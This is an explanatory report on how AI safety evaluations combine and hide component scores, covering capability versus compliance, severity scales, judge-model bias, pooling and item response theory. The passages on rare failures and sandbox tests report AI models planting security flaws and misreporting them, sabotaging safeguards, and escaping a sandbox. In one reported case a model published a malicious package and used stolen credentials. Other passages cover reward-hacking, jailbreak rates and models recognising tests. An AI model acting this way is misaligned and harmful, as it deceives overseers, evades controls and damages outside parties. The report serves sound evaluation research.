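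### Testing before and after safeguards

Developers can measure the two factors more directly by testing a model twice. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before adding safeguards, then test whether the finished model refuses dangerous requests, including when someone tries to get round its safeguards. The first test shows how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed, and the second shows how well they work.

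The researchers illustrated this with four models. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about chemistry relevant to weapons. They then turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on WMDP-Chem | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
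| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

The knowledge test alone would group o1 with GPT-4o, and the compliance test alone would group it with Claude and Gemini. Using both, Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 appears safe to offer as a controlled service as long as OpenAI secures the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They think that Claude and Gemini may be safe even with broader access, and that GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards.

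These conclusions depend on thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which the team chose arbitrarily to illustrate. The researchers also had no access to versions of the models from before their developers added safeguards, so they used questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. The results can't go directly into the formula for harm, because WMDP questions have four options and guessing alone would score about 25%.

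Bowen and colleagues found that few developers reported both kinds of test. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported capabilities for versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but no tests of the safeguards. Google reported only tests of the finished model for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation for R1.

DeepSeek has since commissioned an outside evaluator, Concordia AI, to assess a newer model in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings.

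Developers' guidance now covers both factors, though in separate documents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has one report on testing for dangerous capabilities and another on implementing and assessing safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the safety policies of 12 developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to judge whether the planned responses were adequate. A company that matched the best practice among its peers on every point would score 54%, three times the median score.

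The two factors also support different arguments for releasing a model. *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* uses the term "inability argument" for the claim that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR relied mainly on this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes. The argument gets harder to sustain as models improve, and testers may underestimate a model if they fail to bring out its full ability.

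For biological weapons, some developers have already had to rely on limiting what a model will do. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), several companies released models with stronger safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop such weapons. These models are closer to C than to D, so theft of their weights is more dangerous than it would be for a model like D. *ai companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a forum post, describes the basic plan against misuse as automatic filters that block harmful output, and treats theft of the weights as a separate risk.

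Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests the safeguards of recent models. In November 2026, it put the chance that a single jailbreak attempt would get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because one successful attempt on a more capable model might help an attacker more than several on a weaker one.

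### Harmful behaviour that nobody requested

Complying with harmful requests is only one of the things a model may tend to do. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses three categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Capabilities are what a model can do. Propensities are what it is likely to do, such as making up facts, breaking the law or resisting changes to its goals. Affordances are the opportunities its surroundings give it.

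Most of the benchmarks the team examined have little to do with the code's more dangerous items. A judge model sorted 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to make up facts and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight or copy itself. That gap is less alarming given that four of the six benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning, and the other two, BBQ and TruthfulQA, test for stereotypes and misconceptions.

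One way to measure propensity separately from capability is to make the harmful act so easy that nearly every model could do it. Differences between models' scores then mostly reflect propensity. AgentHarm partly does this by using imitation tools and fairly simple tasks, but within a family of models, the more capable ones still score higher on the tasks they don't refuse. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) nevertheless uses AgentHarm's harm score as its measure of propensity, with the refusal rate as a second measure. If one agent has a higher harm score than another, it may be more prone to do harm or just better at using tools.

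Gray Swan's test of reward hacking gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures how often they cheat to complete them without being asked to. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. But an agent can only take a shortcut it has noticed, so a low rate could again mean either that the agent held back or that it failed to find the shortcut. An evaluator could separate the two by first instructing each agent to look for the shortcut, then checking how often the agents that found it also use it unprompted.

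Another reason propensities are harder to establish than abilities is that some models can tell when they are being tested and change what they do, according to the International AI Safety Report. Solving a hard task without help shows that a model can do it, but behaving well in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

### Whether the joint outcome is enough

Harm happens only when a model both complies with a harmful request and succeeds at it, so it seems reasonable to measure just the joint outcome. Someone who loses money to a scam is no better off if the model behind it usually refuses such requests. The StrongREJECT results support measuring the joint outcome, because counting non-refusals alone greatly overstated the harm.

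When people can use a model only through its developer's service, the joint outcome is the right measure of current harm, provided that the test includes realistic attacks. It predicts harm poorly after an upgrade or a theft, when C and D would no longer have the same score. It is also the wrong measure for an open-weight model whose users can remove the safeguards, because compliance could then approach 1 and harm would depend largely on the model's ability.

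Evaluators can report ability and compliance separately, alongside the product of the two scores. This takes little extra work when the judge model already records refusals. Testing a model before it has safeguards is harder for outsiders because they seldom have access to that version. Developers may also not want to publish exactly how dangerous that version is. Bowen and colleagues suggest giving government AI security institutes access under strict security, and requiring developers to disclose at least whether a model exceeds a threshold set in advance.

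## Information lost before the total is computed

Even if a developer publishes every component score, readers still lack some information they need. Component scores are also summaries, so they omit anything that was not graded or did not happen during the test.

### How bad the failures were

On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a model that gives slightly careless medical advice gets the same mark as one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on a two-way split, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those have levels justified by earlier research, industry standards or similar grounds. For the other 22, the creators relied on their own judgement, let a language model assign the levels, or gave no reason.

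Item-level records that contain only passes and failures don't show how severe each failure was. To find out, someone would have to grade the answers again, which requires their full text.

An evaluator can avoid this by grading severity from the start. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, have a judge model grade each conversation from 0, the most severe kind of failure, to 4. They then calculate

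score = 100 × sum of grades / (4 × number of scenarios)

They also report the critical rate, the share of scenarios that end in a grade of 0, because a high average can hide severe failures. Suppose models E and F take a test with 20 scenarios.

| | Grade 4 | Grade 2 | Grade 0 | Score | Critical rate | Share with grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 12 | 8 | 0 | 80 | 0% | 60% |
| Model F | 16 | 0 | 4 | 80 | 20% | 80% |

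Models E and F have the same score, but only F has critical failures. A pass-or-fail benchmark that accepted only grade 4 or higher would put F ahead, 80% to 60%. If it also accepted grade 2, E would lead, 100% to 80%. A score of 80 is consistent with any critical failure rate from 0 to 20%, and lower scores allow a wider range.

The average also assumes that the steps between grades are equal, so one critical failure counts as much as two failures at grade 2. If each step down were ten times as harmful as the one before, with grade 3 doing 1 unit of harm and grade 0 doing 1,000, E would do 80 units of harm and F 4,000. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers state whether their levels are equal steps, rise more steeply, or mark a catastrophic threshold. The critical rate doesn't depend on the size of the steps, but it ignores everything above grade 0, so a model with grade 1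 on every scenario would have a critical rate of zero.

Pass rates also don't reflect how often each situation arises outside the test. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two types of request. One model fails half of the first type and none of the second, and another model does the reverse. Both score 75%. If users make the first type of request ten times as often as the second, the first model will cause ten times as many failures. Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in implied risk once real-world frequencies are included.

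### A choice between two models in Norway

Gautam and colleagues tried their method on a realistic problem in which a Norwegian public agency wants to run a language model on its own computers, but no suitable Norwegian safety benchmark exists. They wrote 36 scenarios about healthcare, public services, language and safety. In each scenario, an auditor model plays the user for five turns, and a judge model then grades the conversation. The team ran every scenario ten times on Borealis and Gemma 3, two model families that each come in four sizes.

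The largest Borealis model scored 43.7 with a critical rate of 15.3%, while the largest Gemma model scored 37.6 with a critical rate of 22.8%. The table breaks down the differences in percentage points.

| Scenarios | Borealis's score minus Gemma's | Borealis's critical rate minus Gemma's |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | +6.0 | −7.5 |
| Healthcare | +8.2 | −9.0 |
| Public sector | +8.2 | −12.0 |
| Safety | +5.0 | −11.2 |
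| Language | +1.6 | +3.8 |

Borealis outperforms Gemma on both measures in three categories. On language, Borealis has the better average but has critical failures more often, so which model looks safer depends on the measure. At the next smaller size, Gemma is ahead on both measures for language, although Borealis still leads overall.

The language result is weak evidence about these particular models, though. The published rates are consistent with eight language scenarios run ten times each, so the 3.8-point gap would be three more critical failures in 80 conversations. Across all four sizes, Borealis had only two more than Gemma in 320. The overall gap for the largest models is much stronger evidence, with 27 fewer critical failures in 360 conversations.

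Neither model did well in absolute terms, since even the largest Borealis model passed only 21.7% of the time. Gautam and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration of the method and make no recommendation to buyers.

### Good averages and rare failures

A severity scale helps only with failures that occur during the test. Anthropic's automated behavioral audit illustrates the problem. An investigator model puts a Claude model through many simulated situations, and the transcripts are scored for traits such as deception and cooperation with misuse. According to *Overview*, an online summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on how it tested the model), the audit covered about 30 metrics and 2,300 sessions. A companion page, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, gives the model scores of about 1.4 for misaligned behavior and 1.05 for cooperation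 with misuse, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better.

If 1.4 is the mean over 2,300 sessions, it could come from 920 sessions that scored 2 or from 102 that scored 10, with all the others scoring 1 in either case. Changing two sessions from 1 to 10 would raise the mean by less than 0.01, which would disappear in rounding.

The system card describes a very good average with some serious exceptions. Anthropic calls the model "exceptionally well aligned in its average-case behavior" and reports that attempts to misuse it succeeded less than half as often as with Claude Opus 4.6. It also reports a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. Reckless or destructive actions were unusually rare, but they tended to do more damage than those of less capable models.

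A failure rate alone can't show whether that trade is a good one. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, another page of the online summary, reports a test of destructive actions in which Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. Opus 4.5 failed about 31 times as often as Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's failures did 31 times as much damage on average, the two models' expected damage per task would be about the same.

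Some of the behaviours in the card are too rare for a test of a few thousand sessions to find reliably. Anthropic monitored internal use and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses, and clear dishonesty in fewer than 2 in a million. In some of the dishonest cases, earlier versions planted security flaws in software they were supposed to check, then reported the flaws as if they had already been there.

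If something happens once in 10,000 sessions, a test with 2,300 sessions has about a 21% chance of including it at least once. A 95% chance would take about 30,000 sessions. The audit probably does better than this because the investigator model tries to provoke bad behaviour, but nobody can tell from the scores how much better.

Before giving staff access to this model as an agent, Anthropic spent 24 hours on about a dozen quick checks, including a scaled-up version of the audit. The checks found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and the company went ahead. The most worrying behaviours emerged only later, during monitored internal use. Anthropic says that its automated auditor struggles to imitate very long work sessions, and that the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts.

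### A common response to a rare situation

A failure can be rare overall because the situation that triggers it is rare, even if the model usually fails once it is in that situation. For example, Mythos Preview did well on most tests of sabotage. But when outside testers started it partway through a conversation in which it had already sabotaged its safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

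Its successor, Claude Mythos 5, provided a more serious example. In a hacking exercise, the model was supposed to have no internet access, but a configuration error left it connected. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Anthropic later assessed this and three other incidents, and says that its auditing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

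The company searched 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious as these four. But when it recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

A large change in behavior in one rare situation barely moves an average over many situations. Suppose one audit session in 1,000 recreates the exercise, and a severely harmful action scores 10 instead of 1. Reducing the rate of harmful actions in those sessions from 80% to 30% would lower the overall mean by 0.0045 points.

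The system cards for the newer models show that the audit and the recreated exercise can rank them differently. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the audit, and describes Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on "overall misaligned behavior" from the Opus model used for comparison. A reader wouldn't guess from these descriptions that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions at about the same rate, 30%, in the simulated exercise. Both models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on the real internet.

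Anthropic has since added tests for these behaviours, and the models' results on them differ clearly. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes one with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

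This looks like real progress, although Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. The exception was Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic says this suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's behaviour outside tests harder to predict. The company also designed these tests after the incidents, so they can't show how the model would behave in a situation nobody has thought of yet.

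### When sub-scores repeat one another

Judge models often give several sub-scores for the same answer, but these keep the components visible only if the judge distinguishes between them. Psychologists call it the halo effect when an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities.

Suppose a judge's sub-score for each hazard is a weighted average, with 20% weight on the model's true score for that hazard and 80% on the judge's overall impression of the model. Suppose also that this impression equals the average of the true scores. If model A's true scores are 90, 90 and 30, the judge would report 74, 74 and 62. The average is still 70, but the gap between A's best and worst hazards has shrunk from 60 points to 12. Even with all three sub-scores published, A would look almost as even as B.

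In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for overlap of this kind on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users. Four judge models compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above 0.93. When the team had the judges score one criterion at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the models being judged stayed the same, so scoring all the criteria together doesn't explain the high correlations.

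Correlations this high don't prove a halo effect, because models that write more correct answers may really write more complete ones too. Scores on published capability benchmarks also correlate, though the median correlation Epoch AI reports, 0.73, is much lower. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need answers whose correctness and style vary independently.

The table shows the share of variation in overall verdicts that the five criteria left unexplained, even after the team allowed for curved relationships and interactions between criteria.

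| Judge model | Unexplained by the five criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For most of these judges, an answer's five sub-scores together didn't predict the verdict well. The verdicts could contain chance variation or reflect qualities outside the criteria.

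Once the benchmark's software turned the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides the uncertainty. Some of the improvement is legitimate, because combining hundreds of verdicts cancels much of the noise, but the ranking doesn't show how loosely the judges followed their instructions. The study covers only one general-purpose benchmark and four judges that are now old.

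Safety may be a partial exception to the overlap. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 GPT-4o judgements on the same benchmark and identified three factors. Correctness, completeness and style all depended strongly on the same factor, while safety had almost no connection to any of the three. This may be because few of the questions raise safety issues. In the 2025 study, judges often left the safety score blank.

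*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests judges by editing the answers they assess. It proposes that a valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and change it when a small edit alters that quality. The paper applies this test to overclaiming, which combines how many situations a claim covers with how firmly it is stated. All seven judges were more sensitive to one of these parts than to the other, so a single score for overclaiming would give the two unequal weight.

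Agreement between judges can't rule out such problems, because two judges that respond to surface form may agree closely and both be wrong. Chen and colleagues found that simple rules based only on the surface form of answers reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. Agreement also varies between sub-scores. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports high agreement between judges on defence but much lower agreement on harm, so it gives a separate reliability figure for each.

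### How many dimensions Petri measures

Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, has a judge score each transcript on 38 dimensions. Some are specific, such as cooperation with human misuse, while others are broad impressions, such as "concerning". Petri has no set formula for combining the scores, so users who want a total have to choose one.

Gautam and colleagues ran Petri on small models with eight Norwegian scenarios. They compared ordinary models with versions altered to no longer refuse harmful requests, and smaller models with larger ones. Of the 38 dimensions, 13 never registered anything, eight registered something in fewer than 5% of transcripts, and three registered something but didn't meaningfully distinguish the models. Of the remaining 14, four changed when refusals were removed, four changed with model size, and six changed with both.

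If a test never detects a failure on some dimension, every model gets the same score on it. A developer could publish that score as a perfect result, although a longer or different test might have produced failures. The scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour did vary between models, but they mostly failed to separate the ordinary models from the altered ones, so they seem to have reflected capability more than safety.

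The first principal component explained 52.7% of the variance in the 14 active dimensions, and six components explained 90%. If all pairs of dimensions were equally correlated, the first figure would correspond to a correlation of about 0.49. The dimensions overlap considerably, but much less than Arena-Hard's criteria. Part of the overlap probably comes from the choice of models, because removing a model's refusals changes many kinds of behaviour at once.

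### The auditor's and the judge's share of a score

Even a severity score for a single scenario depends on which model asks the questions and which one grades the answers. To measure this, Gautam and colleagues tested their own tool with many combinations of tested model, auditor and judge. For each of the three roles they calculated

partial η² = variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + unexplained variation)

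The result was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These figures needn't add up to 1, because each leaves out the variation due to the other two roles. If the roles' contributions simply added up, the tested model would account for about 38% of all variation, the auditor for 14% and the judge for 12%, with 36% unexplained. These shares are approximate because the design wasn't fully balanced.

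The tested model affects the score most, as it should, and this remained true in separate analyses of the ordinary and altered models. But a score of 60 from one auditor and judge can't be compared with a score of 60 from another pair. Comparing two models under the same judge removes much of the judge's influence, since a strict judge lowers both scores. The auditor's influence doesn't cancel in the same way. As the auditor, GPT-5 pushed all the ordinary models towards failure, which largely erased the differences between them.

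Repeating the test reduces chance variation, though perhaps less than the team suggests. For ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the average of ten runs by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9. But those nine runs were among the ten, so their average was bound to be close. The average of ten new runs would probably differ from the long-run average by nearly 3 points.

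Judges that are about equally accurate can also differ in leniency, since one may pass bad answers while another fails good ones. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as accurate or inaccurate. Switching judges changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points, while accuracy rarely changed. The researchers still consider such judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

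For severe failures, a judge's leniency matters more than its average accuracy. Gautam and colleagues checked how often smaller judges graded conversations "low" or "pass" when GPT-5 had put them in one of the two most severe categories. The smallest judge did so 44% of the time, the two largest about 10%, and GPT-5 itself 4% when it regraded them. If the smallest judge missed 44% of model F's critical failures, F's critical rate would appear as about 11% instead of 20%. Such a judge could still rank the models correctly, so a correct ranking is no evidence that the reported critical rates are right.

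## Measurement methods that keep the components visible

Evaluators can use several methods to show readers the parts of a score. Most require extra test items, models or assumptions.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it preserves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile with error margins | Graded items, sorted by hazard | A score and margin for each hazard | Each hazard's own result | Wide margins or many more items |
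| Partial pooling | The same, plus other scores | A steadier score for each hazard | Typical differences between hazards | Bias for unusual models |
| Multidimensional IRT | Item answers from many models | Several abilities per model | Differences between abilities | Thousands of estimated numbers |
| Short and adaptive tests | Items already tried on many models | An estimate of a benchmark score or ability | Most of the ranking | Detail within the benchmark |
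| Scales of task demands | Items rated for what they require | An ability on each scale | Likely reasons for failure | A list of scales fixed in advance |
| Separate limits | A score and a limit for each hazard | Pass or fail on each | A veto for every hazard | No ranking |
| Pareto comparison | Two or more profiles | "Better throughout" or no verdict | Every trade-off | Often no verdict |
| Item-level release | Every answer and grade | Data that others can regroup | Nearly everything | Leaked questions, extra work |

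### The price of a profile in precision

The simplest method is to publish the profile with a margin of error for each component. If a model passes a share p of n independent items, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The average pass rate on HarmBench in HELM Safety was 67%. For a model with that rate, the standard error is about 2.4 points on all 398 items but 10 points on the 22 items in the category "general harm". A 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so a general harm score of 67% is consistent with a true rate from about 47% to 87%. If two models have general harm scores in this range and their errors are independent, a gap of less than 28 points between them could easily be chance.

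Reducing the error on general harm to 2.4 points would take about 398 items on that subject. Doing the same for all seven HarmBench subjects would take about 2,800 items, seven times as many as the benchmark has. This is affordable for short written requests but not for long agent tasks. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) note in *HiBayES* that a single task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run. At $200 each, 2,400 extra tasks would cost $480,000 per model. Even more items are needed if they are related, because 22 variations on one request contain less information than 22 different requests.

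The margin also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy on the exact items in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar items it represents. The 10 points apply to the wider set. For the 22 items, the only uncertainty is whether the model would give the same answers again. According to NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, evaluators often publish an average without saying which they mean. The wider set is usually what matters for safety, since attackers won't limit themselves to the 22 requests tested.

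### Borrowing strength from other scores

Exam boards have the same problem with short sub-tests. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, advise against reporting a sub-score that is too unreliable to believe or that adds nothing to the total. Haberman's criterion serves the same purpose. But an evaluator doesn't have to choose between a noisy sub-score and the total, because a weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. Wainer, Vevea and colleagues (2001), in *Augmented Scores*, call this "borrowing strength", and statisticians call it partial pooling. In its simplest form,

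estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × prediction from the other scores

w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here e is the standard error of the component's own score, and s is the typical distance between models' true scores on that component and their predicted scores. A larger e gives the component's own score less weight.

Suppose a biological weapons test has 22 items, so e is about 10 points, and models' true scores are usually within about 5 points of what their other hazard scores predict. Then w = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the typical error of the estimate is 4.5 points instead of 10. Reducing the error that much would otherwise require five times as many items.

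Model A scores 30 on biological weapons and 90 on the other two hazards. If the other scores predict 90 for biological weapons, A's estimated score there is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78. Model B scores 70 on everything, so its estimate stays at 70, and A looks safer than B on the one hazard where it is far more dangerous. The 95% range for A's estimate is 69 to 87, far above its measured score of 30. More data would reduce the bias but not remove it. With 398 items on biological weapons instead of 22, the estimate would be about 41.

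The bias arises because the method treats a 60-point departure from the pattern as practically impossible. An evaluator can guard against this by checking for large gaps between the raw score and the prediction. With these numbers, the gap should be about 11 points, so a gap of 60 is more than five times the usual size and very unlikely to be due to chance. Publishing the raw score next to the pooled one would let readers see the gap.

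Rios (2016), in *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores*, argues for judging the usefulness of sub-scores person by person, because they may be informative about some individuals even where they add nothing for test-takers as a whole. Others have doubted whether pooled sub-scores are valid, since they partly reflect performance on other subjects. Sinharay, Haberman and Wainer (2011), in *Do Adjusted Subscores Lack Validity?*, dispute that objection.

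Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute pool AI evaluation results at several levels at once, such as items within subjects and subjects within broader fields. Their method gives usable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, whereas conventional tests need at least 20 to 30 per group. However, the evaluator has to state starting assumptions about the likely values, run a slower calculation and check that it has converged.

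They also point out that analysing each field separately tends to exaggerate how specialised models are, because some models will score unusually high or low in a field by chance. Partial pooling removes many of these false specialists, but it also makes real ones, like model A, harder to detect.

### Several abilities in one formula

Multidimensional IRT replaces the single ability in the item response formula with several:

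P(pass) = sigmoid(a₁ × ability₁ + a₂ × ability₂ + … + d)

Each a is the item's discrimination for one ability, and d sets how easy the item is overall. With only one ability, the formula reduces to the earlier one, with d equal to −a × difficulty.

A high ability can compensate for a low one even within a single item. For example, on an item with discriminations of 1.5 and 0.5 and a d of −1, a model with abilities of 2 and −1 has a probability of sigmoid(3 − 0.5 − 1), or 82%, of answering correctly. A model with abilities of 1 and 2 has the same probability, since sigmoid(1.5 + 1 − 1) is also 82%. Only their results on other items, with different discriminations, can distinguish the two models.

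In a confirmatory fit, the analyst decides beforehand which abilities each item draws on and sets the item's discriminations on all other abilities to zero. Stewart and colleagues did this when they assigned separate abilities to direct, contextual and copyright requests. In an exploratory fit, the software estimates every discrimination, and the analyst interprets the abilities afterwards.

Exploratory fits have a rotation problem, because different sets of abilities can fit the data equally well. Suppose the two abilities are refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. An analyst could replace them with "judgement", their sum divided by √2, and "strictness", the first minus the second, divided by √2.

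| | Refusing harmful, answering harmless | Judgement, strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a very cautious model | 2, −2 | 0, 2.8 |
| Discriminations of a harmful request | 1, 0 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Discriminations of a harmless request | 0, 1 | 0.7, −0.7 |

Both columns give the model an 88% chance of refusing the harmful request and a 12% chance of answering the harmless one. Their probabilities also match for every other model and item, so no amount of data can show whether this model is "excellent at one thing and terrible at another" or "average in judgement and very strict".

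Analysts choose a solution by convention. Varimax, a common rule, keeps the abilities uncorrelated and favors solutions in which most discriminations are either large or close to zero. Oblimin also favors a simple pattern but lets the abilities correlate. The choice affects the numbers in a model's profile and the names that seem to suit the abilities, but not the predictions.

A confirmatory fit avoids the problem because the zeros determine the abilities, but the analyst's grouping may be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* applied an exploratory method to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The four main factors looked like kinds of thinking, such as multi-step calculation and recall of facts, and items from the same school subject often depended on different factors. A confirmatory fit with one ability per subject would have missed these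 differences within subjects. The interpretation is tentative because GPT-5 proposed the factor names and researchers then revised them.

Both kinds of fit need answers from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 134 models for their exploratory fits, and the version with four abilities had about 25,000 parameters to estimate. They based their main results on a more constrained design with one ability per benchmark and used the exploratory fits to check it.

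Even a formula with only one ability can give unstable estimates when fitted to so few models. When the team fitted it separately to two halves of the models, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated most in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 76%.

A one-ability model can fit well overall even when more abilities are needed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page gives results for one such model, the Rasch model, on 81 AI models. When the lab hid a fifth of the answers, the Rasch model gave a random pass a higher predicted chance of passing than a random failure 92% of the time. Stewart and colleagues still got better predictions with three abilities. Much of the 92% is probably due to some AI models refusing far more than others and some requests being far easier to refuse.

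### Shorter tests for each ability

If testing every component in full is too expensive, an evaluator can look for the items that reveal most about each ability. Item response theory measures this by an item's information:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

where a is the discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. The product P × (1 − P) is largest at 50%, so an item is most useful for models that could go either way on it. The table shows two items that both have a difficulty of 0.5.

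| Model's ability | Information, discrimination 2 | Information, discrimination 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For a model with ability 0.5, ten items like the first give a standard error of about 0.32, and 160 items like the second would be needed to match that. The first item is sharper, but it is almost useless for a model with ability 3.5, because nearly every such model passes it.

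A fixed short test includes items that are informative across the whole range of abilities. An adaptive test picks the most informative item for its current estimate of the model's ability, grades the answer, updates the estimate and repeats.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items each, one per factor they had found. The 75 items make up less than 2% of the full set. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and then tested the remaining quarter.

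| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items carefully improved the ranking on truthfulness the most and barely improved the ranking on contextual harm. Replacing the separate tests with one pooled test of all eight benchmarks, using the same number of items, lowered the rank correlation for TruthfulQA from 0.73 to 0.60.

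Adaptive tests had the clearest advantage over random selection when they were very short. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18–34% less error than ten random items, and cost 97–99% less than running each benchmark in full. With 25 items, the advantage fell to 4–21%. By 50 items, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 items per benchmark may therefore not need adaptive selection, especially as it requires first running every item on many other models. The chosen items may also become less informative as models change.

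A short test also gives less detail about anything narrower than what it was built to measure. Twenty-five random HarmBench items would include only one or two on general harm, so they could estimate a model's refusal strictness but could not reveal a weakness on that subject. However, answers to individual items can reveal an abnormal test run even when the total score looks ordinary, for example when a model fails easy items but passes much harder ones.

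### Scales based on what tasks demand

The abilities that analysts infer with item response theory and factor analysis depend on which models they test. If all the models in a sample are equally good at something, no factor will reflect it, as the ADeLe Team argues in an essay on its own alternative method. In that method, the team defines the scales before testing any model.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, describe this method, called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". It has 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a task harder, namely its length and how unfamiliar it is. The method works in three steps:

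1. A language model rates every item on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, using written rubrics with examples. Each level is meant to be about ten times as rare as the one below, so roughly one person in a thousand could solve an item at level 4. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks.
2. The model under test answers the items. For each scale, the researchers keep only the items on which no other demand is higher, and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level.
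3. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

A model's ability barely depends on the mix of easy and hard items. Llama 3.1 405B passed 62% of the 3,785 items used to measure its knowledge of the natural sciences, and its ability was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would have lowered its pass rate to below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

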